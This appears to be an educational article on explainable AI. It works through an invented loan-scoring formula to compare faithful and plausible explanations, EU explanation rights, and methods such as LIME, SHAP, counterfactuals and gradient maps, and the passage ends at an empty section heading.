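# Explaining an AI system's recommendation, finding its errors and correcting it

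## Recommendations, explanations and the people who need them

Banks, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise on individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan, order a scan or interview a candidate. The system's output about a case is a recommendation, which a person or an institution may follow or reject. An explanation is an account of why the system produced that recommendation. The research field that tries to supply explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of the demand for explanations arises because recommendations can be wrong. People need to know what produced a recommendation before they can argue with it, and whoever maintains the system needs to know before they can repair it.

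### A loan application

Consider an invented lender whose system scores every application from three features. (A feature is one input that a model uses.) The features are annual income, existing debt and postcode. With income and debt in thousands, the rule is:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − debt
− 15 if the postcode carries a flag for past defaults
− a further 10 if the postcode carries the flag and debt exceeds 10

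The system recommends approval for scores of 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 15 and a flagged postcode. The calculation starts at 40, adds 30 for income and subtracts 15 for debt, which gives 55. The flag then lowers the score by 15, and by another 10 because the debt is above 10. The final score is 30, and the lender refuses the loan.

The last deduction depends on both the flag and the debt. Removing the flag or lowering the debt to 10 eliminates it, so those 10 points can't be attributed to either feature alone.

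The lender's staff and the applicant see only the inputs and the result, not this arithmetic. A reader who has the rule can check any explanation of the refusal against it, but hardly anyone can do this with a real system.

### How a trained model reaches a recommendation

A person could have written the lender's rule by hand, but machine learning produces rules from examples. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans and whether each was repaid. They choose a family of mathematical functions that turn features into outputs, and a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the recorded outcome. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the function, step by step, to reduce the average loss on the past cases. The developers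 test the result on cases they held back from training. If it predicts those well, they usually put it to use. If not, they change the settings and train again. Nobody has to know at any point which patterns the function has picked up, because the test measures only how well it predicts.

This hardly matters for a function as small as the lender's, because anyone with access can read its few numbers. It matters more for a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, gives the example of a network that processes images. Its first layers may learn to detect edges, and deeper layers combine edges into shapes and eventually faces. The edge detector emerges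 during training because it helps to reduce the loss, without any programmer writing it. Large language models, the networks that generate text in chatbots, are built on the same principle and can contain hundreds of billions of weights, very few of which mean anything on their own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the builders' position: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

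An engineer can have access to every weight of a network and still be unable to explain why it rejected a particular applicant. Stein and Raidl call this prediction opacity, meaning that people do not know which real-world patterns the learned function encodes. They distinguish it from learning opacity, a lack of understanding of how training arrived at that function. They argue that full access to the training process does not remove learning opacity, because training has features of a complex system. Its outcome is sensitive to the starting weights and the training data, and each adjustment affects the next. Removing those properties would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent. This conclusion applies only to training, and it leaves open how far someone could work out what a finished network computes without knowing how training produced it.

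Complexity is only one reason a system may be opaque. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper on machine learning in astronomy, cites Burrell, who listed technical illiteracy and corporate or state secrecy as sources of opacity alongside scale and complexity. The loan rule is opaque because the lender keeps it secret. If the lender published it, the applicant could check the refusal with a calculator, which they could not do with the published weights of a large neural network.

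### What an explanation can be about, and how it can go wrong

Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns one recommendation and global if it describes the model's behaviour over all the inputs it might receive. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives a local example in which an applicant's income explains a decision if the model would probably decide the same way for anyone else with that income, whatever their age. A correct local explanation can still be a poor description of the model. The postcode flag caused the refusal of the applicant who scored 30, but someone with the same debt and postcode and an income of 120 scores 60 and gets the loan. Global explanations can leave individual decisions unexplained. In the lender's model, more income always raises the score, but knowing this gives the refused applicant almost no idea why they were refused.

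An explanation of either kind is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing or it agrees with what they expected. Suppose the lender writes to tell the applicant that their debt was too high for their income. The letter is plausible, and most loan officers would accept it. But it is unfaithful, because the model gives a person with the same income and debt a score of 55, and approval, if they live in a postcode without a flag.

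*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, argues that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. One of its examples is a system with a separate component for writing explanations, trained on explanations written by people. The component learns to produce text that sounds like a good explanation, but nothing in its training requires that text to reflect the model's actual calculation. The paper suggests that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. Common measures of quality do not detect this problem. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often score plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights in a text with the words human annotators highlighted. An explanation can score well on that comparison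 even if the model reached its answer in a different way.

Language models increase the difficulty because they can write a fluent justification for any output. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on the use of AI in policing, warns that most users cannot distinguish these justifications from genuine reasoning. Checking faithfulness directly would require seeing the reasoning, so researchers use indirect tests instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely devoted to them, points out that they rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to another. Checking an explanation of the loan rule takes only arithmetic, but checking one of a large network remains an open research problem.

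Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation of a recommendation comes after training, from a method separate from the model's own computation. Internal transparency means that a person can see and follow the computation that produced the recommendation. The lender's formula would offer internal transparency to anyone allowed to see it. A consultant who never saw the formula but inferred the reasons for a refusal from how the system treats various applications would be giving a post-hoc explanation.

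According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), the weakness of most post-hoc methods is that they rely on an approximation of the model. The survey also classes many tools for examining the inside of a network as post-hoc, because they reconstruct the network's internal activity with some error. Examining a network's internal activity therefore does not by itself make the network transparent. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats an explanation's source and scope as independent, although it finds that most methods for reading tissue images are both post-hoc and local.

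The source matters most when someone wants to repair a fault. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) cautions that a post-hoc account may fit the behaviour people observe and have little to do with the underlying fault. Suppose the consultant studies a few hundred of the lender's refusals and concludes that the system is harsh on debt, which would fit many of the cases. A developer who softened the penalty for debt on that advice would leave the postcode flag in place.

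### From listed rules to opaque networks

The first systems that explained their advice could do so fairly easily because people had written their rules. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, used several hundred rules such as this one: if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is certainty) that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program recorded each goal it pursued and each rule it tried, including why a rule had failed. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed, in English, the rule that needed the answer, listing the conditions already established separately from the one still open. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind an earlier conclusion, or a reminder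 that the doctor had supplied the fact. The feature started as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project by its members, and a later survey of 200 physicians ranked good explanations first among the requirements for such a program. But MYCIN contained no information about why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions, so a student who asked was only shown the rule again.

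Neural networks have no such rules to print. Researchers did look inside them early on. Barez and colleagues mention Elman's 1991 analysis of a small network's internal states as it read sentences word by word, and work from 2014 that showed what the layers of an image classifier had learned. But networks became useful much faster than they became understandable, and in August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, presented a programme called Explainable AI. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the briefing for prospective contractors, listed six questions that users of current systems could not answer, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?" The briefing gave the question about correction less weight than the rest, adding "perhaps" to the aim of conveying how to correct mistakes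 and treating correctability as extra credit in the evaluation plan. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to the retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper hostile to much of the field, argue that the programme pushed post-hoc methods into the mainstream and left models that people can read directly as an afterthought. The 2016 plan does not fully support this, since it included more structured and interpretable models as one of three lines of research.

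### Three users and their questions

DARPA's intended user was a person who depends on a system's recommendations and has to decide when to trust them. Other people also need explanations, and they ask about different things. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for XAI methods, distinguishes between subject experts, the people affected and developers.

The first of these is the professional who has to decide whether to follow the advice, such as a loan officer, radiologist or recruiter. They need to know whether the recommendation is sound in this case, and they judge that partly by comparing the system's reasons with what they know about the work. A loan officer who learned that the same application would have passed without the postcode flag could ask whether anything in the applicant's own record justifies the refusal. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) notes that people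 who process loan applications may have a relatively weak legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, and that they need to understand their own liability if they act on an improper recommendation.

The person affected asks why the outcome occurred and what could change it, and these questions can have different answers. An applicant who wants to qualify next year needs to know what to change about their finances. One who thinks the refusal was incorrect needs to know what the system relied on in order to contest it, including things they cannot change, like a flag on their postcode. In some places the law entitles the person affected to reasons. They also have the least power of anyone involved, since (as *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* observes) companies sometimes use a system's opacity to evade liability, and the staff who handle the case may have no incentive to take the applicant's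 side.

A developer looks for faults, usually across many cases at once. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, choosing features and improving training data among developers' uses of explanations. At the lender, a developer would examine the refused applicant's case along with others to find out whether the list of flagged postcodes is out of date and whether the extra 10 points reflect a real pattern of defaults.

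One explanation will rarely serve all of them. The lender's formula is perfectly faithful, and a developer could use it at once, but many applicants would struggle to work out from it what to do next. Regulators and auditors also demand formality, which can conflict with the simplicity other readers want. People also change roles as they work. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that people adopted the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. For example, a loan officer who sees a third odd refusal from the same postcode in a week may start to ask, as a developer would, whether the system has a fault.

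## What an explanation of one recommendation should provide

The refused loan applicant needs a fuller explanation than a letter that mentions internal policy, but does not need a full account of the lender's model. Psychologists, standards bodies and courts have considered what such an explanation should contain, and their work supports six requirements. The applicant has an income of 60,000, a debt of 15,000 and a flagged postcode, and scored 30 when approval requires 50. The lender could meet each requirement in a sentence or two.

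### Six requirements

The most basic thing an explanation should provide is an account of which data the system used and how. The lender could write: "We used your income, your debt and your postcode. Your income raised your score. Your debt lowered it, and so did the record of defaults in your postcode." A list of inputs alone would omit the important part, which is how each input affected the score. Loan applicants expect to give an address, but few would guess that it could lower their score by 25 points.

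The applicant will also ask why they got this result instead of the one they expected. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and found that people usually ask why one event happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. In one of the review's examples, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Miller also cites user studies by Lim and Dey, which found that software users often asked "Why not...?"

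The loan refusal has a different correct explanation for each foil. Compared with someone who has the same finances but lives elsewhere, the applicant failed because of their postcode. Compared with a neighbour who has the same debt and got a loan on an income of 120,000, they failed because of their income. If the lender approved them last year, with the same address and income but only 5,000 of debt, they failed this time because of their debt. For the first foil, the lender could write: "An applicant with your income and debt in a postcode without a flag would have scored 55 and got the loan." But lenders usually write before the applicant has asked anything, so they have to guess the foil. Miller cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's warning that the obvious default, explaining why the event happened rather than not happening, would require listing every cause.

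An explanation should also show what change would have altered the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and *Semantics and explanation* (2020) attributes the idea to Wachter and colleagues, who proposed it for people affected by algorithmic decisions. The lender could write: "We would have approved the loan if your debt had been 5,000 or less, or if your income had been 100,000 or more." Both statements are true, and the applicant could use them to plan for next year. But they don't mention the postcode, so an applicant who received only this sentence would not learn that the flag exists. The sentence also leaves out combinations that might suit the applicant better, such as a debt of 10,000 with an income of 70,000.

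The applicant should also learn how reliable the recommendation is, and whether their case lies outside what the system can judge. The score shows neither. A score of 30 is far enough below the threshold that the refusal was not a close call under the lender's rule, but the rule itself may be bad. Reliability is especially hard for lenders to judge because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. An honest lender might write, "We have repayment records for only twelve people with scores like yours, so our estimate of your risk is rough."

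The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this requirement "knowledge limits" and made it one of the four principles for explainable AI it published in 2021. A system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. The other three principles are that the system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that the intended readers should be able to understand these explanations, and that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. Reliability figures can't replace reasons, though. Miller found that people are dissatisfied with a statistical generalisation unless a cause comes with it.

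Fifth, an explanation should give the reader the information they need to check or challenge the recommendation. For example, it might say, "You gave us your address, and the flag comes from a list that we last updated in 2021. If either is wrong, write to us and a member of staff will reassess your application." This helps an applicant who wants to contest the refusal, which a counterfactual does not.

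Finally, everything the lender writes in the explanation has to be faithful to the computation, since any of the sentences above could be false. The lender could add, "We calculated these figures with the same version of the system that scored your application." The applicant can't confirm that, so somebody else may have to.

### Where the requirements conflict

An explanation that met all six requirements in full would be too long for most people to read. According to Miller, people keep explanations short by selecting one or two causes from a very large number, with some bias. The selection matters in the loan case because clearing the debt would raise the score to 55, and so would removing the flag. A lender who had to name one main reason could truthfully name the debt rather than the flag, and would have a strong incentive to do so.

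US credit rules address this by requiring lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, generally no more than four. They do not accept "the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score" as a reason. Under these rules, the lender's letter would include the postcode, because the model has only three features. If the model had several hundred, a list of four reasons could easily omit the one that the applicant would have contested.

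Afroogh and colleagues argue that a perfectly faithful and complete explanation would simply be the model again, so any usable explanation of an opaque model must fall short. They are right about completeness, but a short explanation can still be exact, such as a lender's statement that "Without the flag you would have scored 55."

The conflict eases if the reader can ask for more. Miller describes explanation as a social exchange in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes. The applicant could start with the sentence about the postcode, then ask where the flag came from and how much it counts. Few systems have worked this way. Hoffman and colleagues, whose study Afroogh and colleagues summarise, began with 165 articles and selected 34 systems, published between 2019 and 2021, that generated explanations automatically. They sorted the explanations into seven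 categories: basic surface features, instances of success, instances of failure, the AI's reasoning, diagnosis of failures, exploration, and interactive adaptation. Designers used interactive adaptation least, although it contributed most to understanding.

Afroogh and colleagues treat this as evidence that the field should stop trying to explain opaque models and instead verify their outputs or build models that people can read. But if one kind of explanation helps more than the others and is rarely offered, the more natural conclusion is that designers should offer it more often. The sample also predates current chatbots, which let anyone ask a follow-up question, though their answers may be unfaithful.

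### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR does give people this right.

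The case (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company. When CK asked for the reasons, the company told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. A Vienna court later saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the profile behind the refusal had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. If the court was right, the explanation CK received was unfaithful and didn't match the result.

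The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her verify all this, the company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This information would help CK a lot in checking her score but very little in understanding it.

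In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person can require a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This makes a counterfactual an acceptable form of explanation in a case like hers, but not a compulsory one.

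The word "actually" in the Court's formula makes faithfulness part of the legal duty. If the profile that led to the refusal differed from the "equal weighting" result that CK received, the company has to explain the difference. CK must also be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The provisional English text of the judgment lacks those words at that point, but an account of the procedure could hardly leave out how the data were used. On this reading, the invented lender would take a risk by sending only the sentence about lowering the debt, because the applicant could not tell from it that the system used their postcode. The right to check that the data are correct comes from a different part of the same article.

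Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it did not have to disclose more because of trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making such a claim must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information that contains other people's data. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. Under the Court's procedure, an official can examine a formula that the applicant never sees, which partly answers the worry about who confirms that an explanation is faithful.

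Two newer laws, Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit and the AI Act, contain their own explanation rights. The AI Act imposes special duties on systems it classes as high-risk.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing | May 2018 |
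| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | Assessments of a consumer's creditworthiness that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision | Originally 2 August 2026; uncertain since the 2026 amendments |

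The GDPR's word "solely" could exclude many recommendations, since a loan officer often makes the final decision. The Court narrowed this gap in an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023), when it held that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Directive avoids the problem because it only requires automated processing to be involved. Article 86 also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output, but only for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment. AI built into medical devices comes under another annex, so a patient could not use Article 86 to ask why such a device recommended a scan.

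Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that the Directive therefore applies to credit scoring instead of Article 86. If so, the loan applicant would rely on the Directive, and Article 86 would matter more to a rejected job candidate.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, has made it less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. According to the National Law Review, the regulation moved the application date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new date is in Article 113 and applies to systems classified as high-risk under Annex III. But Article 86 is in the Act's provisions on remedies, not the chapter that sets the duties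 for high-risk systems, so a delay to those duties does not by itself settle when the individual's right begins. A job candidate who invokes that right before December 2027 is likely to face a dispute about the date.

The Directive, as adopted in 2023, requires member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. The GDPR right could also change. The law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI Act's amendments had passed.

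### Whether a justification would be enough

A justification gives good reasons for a decision, whereas a causal explanation describes what produced it. Górski argues that the right to an explanation should include a justification, and that technical accounts of a model give credit applicants little they can use. A judge justifies a ruling by setting out the facts and the relevant law and connecting them in an argument, and isn't expected to describe the mental processes behind it. A judge who relies on an expert can't just report the expert's conclusion, and Górski thinks that a bank that relies on a credit score likewise owes its customers a justification. Górski also cites research in which lawyers saw passages of text with highlights on the parts that had most influenced an AI system's classification, and were unsure what to make of the highlights.

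The objection is right that none of the six requirements obliges the lender to defend its use of the postcode. The applicant could have the complete formula and still not know why their neighbours' defaults should count against them. EU law partly requires that defence. Article 18(3) of the Directive, which Górski quotes, limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", so the lender would have to argue that the flag qualifies. Under official guidance on the GDPR, companies should likewise explain why they consider the categories of data they use pertinent.

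A justification becomes dangerous when it replaces the causal account. Górski accepts that a judge's written reasons may omit bias or intuition that influenced the decision. The lender could likewise add a careful argument from its lending policy to the plausible letter about debt without mentioning the postcode. The letter might pass a review that checked only its reasoning. A judge who gives a reason in one case is under pressure to apply it in the next, but the letter would not commit the lender to anything, because the model would keep deducting points for the postcode whatever reasons the staff wrote down.

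The lender's motives also matter. Miller notes that if the purpose of an explanation is to generate trust, giving a convincing explanation could sometimes matter more than giving the true cause, and that the explainer's goal then differs from that of the person who wants to understand. This applies to a lender that wants fewer complaints.

Górski describes how American courts let the algorithm behind COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, stay secret because there was a separate justification for the decision. That is reasonable if the judge would have made the same decision without the score, but checking this requires some account of what the score contributed. The same is true of the loan, where the lender has to explain what caused the decision before justifying it. The causes determine what the lender must justify, which here includes the flag as well as the debt.

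## Explanations computed from outside the model

Most post-hoc explanation methods work much like a consultant who has never seen the lender's formula but can make up applications, submit them and note the scores. The methods differ in which made-up cases they use and in how they summarize the results for a human reader. Comparing each method's explanations with the lender's formula shows what the method gets right and what it misses.

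### Fitting a straight line near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost like a simple one for cases close to the one in question. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

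Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model being examined, each z is an altered copy of the original case x, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short enough to read. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and x grows, at a rate set by σ, which the user chooses. Copies of a text have some words removed, and copies of a photograph have some patches greyed out.

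For the refused loan applicant (income 60, debt 15 and a flagged postcode, with money in thousands), the consultant could vary the numbers instead. Suppose the sample contains various incomes, debts between 11 and 19, and postcodes with and without a flag. Every debt in it is above 10, so every flagged copy loses the full 25 points, and the lender's rule reduces to

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − debt − 25 if the postcode carries a flag

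This is already a weighted sum, so LIME recovers it exactly, including the postcode penalty that the lender's letter about debt left out. But an applicant relying on the slope of −1 per thousand of debt would expect to gain 5 points by cutting the debt from 15 thousand to 10 thousand. The real gain is 15 points, because the extra deduction disappears at 10 thousand, and no sampled point was close enough to that level to show the change.

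A wider sample doesn't solve the problem. If the consultant takes flagged applications with debts spread evenly from 5 to 25 thousand and weights them equally, the best-fitting slope is about −1.6 points per thousand. This slope predicts a gain of 8 points for the same cut, which is still too low. It is also now too steep for small changes that don't cross the threshold, where each extra thousand of debt takes off exactly 1 point.

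Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result. This would reveal the problem with the wide sample, where the line fits badly, but not with the narrow one, where it fits perfectly. They also described a problem that no choice of sample would fix. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of important patches can't explain why, because the tone is in all of them.

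### Dividing the difference between two applicants

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players whose contributions depend on who else takes part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to bring several explanation methods together under the name SHAP. A SHAP explanation takes the difference between the model's actual output and its output for a reference, and divides it among the features.

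A reference applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 5 and no flag scores 55. The refused applicant scored 30, so there is a difference of −25 to divide among the features. The consultant can change the reference applicant's features to the refused applicant's one at a time and record how the score changes at each step. These changes depend on the order of the steps. Raising the debt from 5 to 15 lowers the score by 10 points if the flag is absent and by 20 if it is present. The Shapley method averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

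| Order of changes | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, postcode | +10 | −10 | −25 |
| Income, postcode, debt | +10 | −20 | −15 |
| Debt, income, postcode | +10 | −10 | −25 |
| Debt, postcode, income | +10 | −10 | −25 |
| Postcode, income, debt | +10 | −20 | −15 |
| Postcode, debt, income | +10 | −20 | −15 |
| Average | +10 | −15 | −20 |

The averages add up to −25, as they must. The general formula for feature i gives the same result without listing the orders:

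φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score of a hybrid applicant whose values for the features in S come from the refused applicant and whose other values come from the reference.

The number of hybrids doubles with each added feature, from 8 with three features to more than 8 million with 23, so software usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample of hybrids. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, fits a weighted sum much as LIME does, but it weights the hybrids so that the exact solution is the Shapley values.

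Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof takes the value function v as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the values are unique only after one chooses how to fill in the missing features, and that this choice affects the values.

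The guarantee about the sum doesn't extend to hybrids that combine features of the two applicants. For a person with the reference's income, the applicant's debt and no flag, the attributions would give a score of 55 − 15 = 40, but the lender's formula gives 45. Four of the six possible hybrids are off by 5 points, because the method splits the joint deduction of 10 equally between debt and postcode. That split is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the three averages can't tell that the two features interact.

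### Searching for a different result

A program that produces counterfactual explanations searches for the smallest change that works. For the loan, it has to find an application x′ that minimises

D(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 50

where D is again a measure of distance. Three changes to a single feature achieve this: an income of 100, a debt of 5 or no flag. Each of these is exactly true of the model, and the consultant can confirm it by submitting the changed application. LIME's slope has no such guarantee.

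The change the search returns depends on what counts as small. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual criteria as proximity (distance from the original), sparsity (how few features change) and plausibility (how much the result resembles a real case). The three single changes tie on sparsity. If the consultant measures straight-line distance and counts each thousand of income or debt as one unit, the smallest change to the applicant's finances alters both, to an income of 64 and a debt of 7. If the flag also counts as one unit, removing it is a much smaller change, though the applicant can't do that without moving house.

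Search programs also add some variation because few of them try every possibility. One mode of a program called DiCE replaces randomly chosen features with values from other people's records. It replaces one feature at first, then more, and returns the first set of replacements that changes the result. Running it again with a different random seed can produce a different explanation for the same person.

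### Rules and heat maps

Anchors explains a single prediction with an if-then rule. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of a rule-based method. The program adds conditions until nearly all the sampled cases that meet them get the same result. For the loan, it might produce "refuse if the postcode carries a flag and the debt is 15 or more". This rule matches the lender's formula for every income below 100. If only 3 in 100 sampled applications have an income of 100 or more, the rule is right at least 97% of the time, and the program would probably accept it. The applicant would not learn from this rule that a high enough income would have secured the loan.

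Gradient methods are most common for images. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. For the loan applicant, it is 0.5 for income and −1 for debt, the same slopes that LIME found in its narrow sample. For a photograph, the software computes the gradient of the predicted label's score for every pixel and colours the pixels with the largest values to make a heat map. Calculating gradients requires access to the network's weights, so these methods aren't strictly outside the model, but a person still can't follow the computation by looking at the map.

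There are several refinements. One of them multiplies each gradient by the value of the input. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map of regions instead of pixels. Integrated gradients uses a reference input x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight path from the reference to the actual input:

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For a smooth network, these attributions add up to the difference in output, as Shapley values do. The method would work badly for the lender's rule. The score drops by 25 points between the reference applicant and the refused one, but it drops in jumps that have no gradient, so the average gradient would miss them.

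### How the comparison decides the answer

The reference in a Shapley calculation determines which question the explanation answers, just as the foil does. If the reference is a person with the same finances and no flag, the calculation attributes the whole difference of −25 to the postcode. If it is the neighbour with an income of 120, all −30 goes to income, and if it is the applicant's own file from last year, all −20 goes to debt.

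*The Explanation Game* (2019) describes the typical reference as the model's average output or its output for some baseline input. Using an average requires choosing whom to average over. If the lender averaged over only applicants from flagged postcodes, the postcode's attribution would be correctly calculated as zero, even though the applicant would have got the loan without the flag.

Another choice is how to handle correlated features. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output for people who have the same values for the features in S. Since this is hard to compute, they also allow an approximation that treats features as independent and fills in the missing ones with values from the general population. Suppose the loan form asks for a phone prefix, which the formula ignores but which always reveals whether the postcode carries a flag. Under the original definition, the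 prefix and the postcode receive equal attributions because they are equally informative about the likely score. Under the approximation, the prefix correctly gets zero, but the calculation includes impossible people whose prefix and postcode contradict each other.

Errors like this can matter a great deal in practice. Afroogh and colleagues cite an explanation that suggested a criminal justice model depended on race, when the model probably depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

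They also warn against reading even a faithful attribution as a fact about the world. A model may use an applicant's age only to adjust other features that vary with age. Age then appears important in the explanation although it doesn't predict default. A loan officer could wrongly conclude from this accurate explanation of the model that older people default more often.

### Disagreement between methods

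The refused applicant might ask how much it would help to reduce the debt from 15 thousand to 5 thousand. LIME's narrow slope gives 10 points. The Shapley value for the same 10 thousand of debt is 15 points. Submitting the application with the lower debt gains 20 points. All three numbers come from correct calculations on the same small formula.

Different explanation methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They developed ways to measure it and interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered it in their daily work. They argued that the field lacks principled ways for practitioners to tell which of two conflicting explanations is reliable.

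Defenders of these methods have replied in different ways. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explainers agree, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement. This could make explanations less confusing, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can miss the same thing. A plain gradient and LIME with a narrow sample agree perfectly about the applicant's debt, and both miss the threshold at 10. Training for agreement also can't help someone whom an existing model has already refused.

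Kathirgamanathan and colleagues treat disagreement between explanations as useful information. Their interface shows attributions from LIME and two versions of SHAP next to rules taken from the same model, and on a German credit dataset it revealed conflicts that no single method would have shown. Three specialists found that it helped them avoid trusting predictions too much, although the one without a background in explainable AI struggled to connect the rules with the attributions. A test with three people can't establish much, and users must still judge which explanation is right when they conflict.

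*Position* (Karimi, 2026) argues that the true causal model of the system would provide a correct explanation to compare methods with, since it determines what would happen under any change. This contradicts the common view that methods disagree because no such explanation exists. The loan example partly supports the paper's argument, because the formula shows what a debt of 5 would do. But the formula doesn't determine which change or comparison the explanation should describe, and that accounts for a good part of the disagreement over the applicant's debt.

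### What adding up to the total cannot tell

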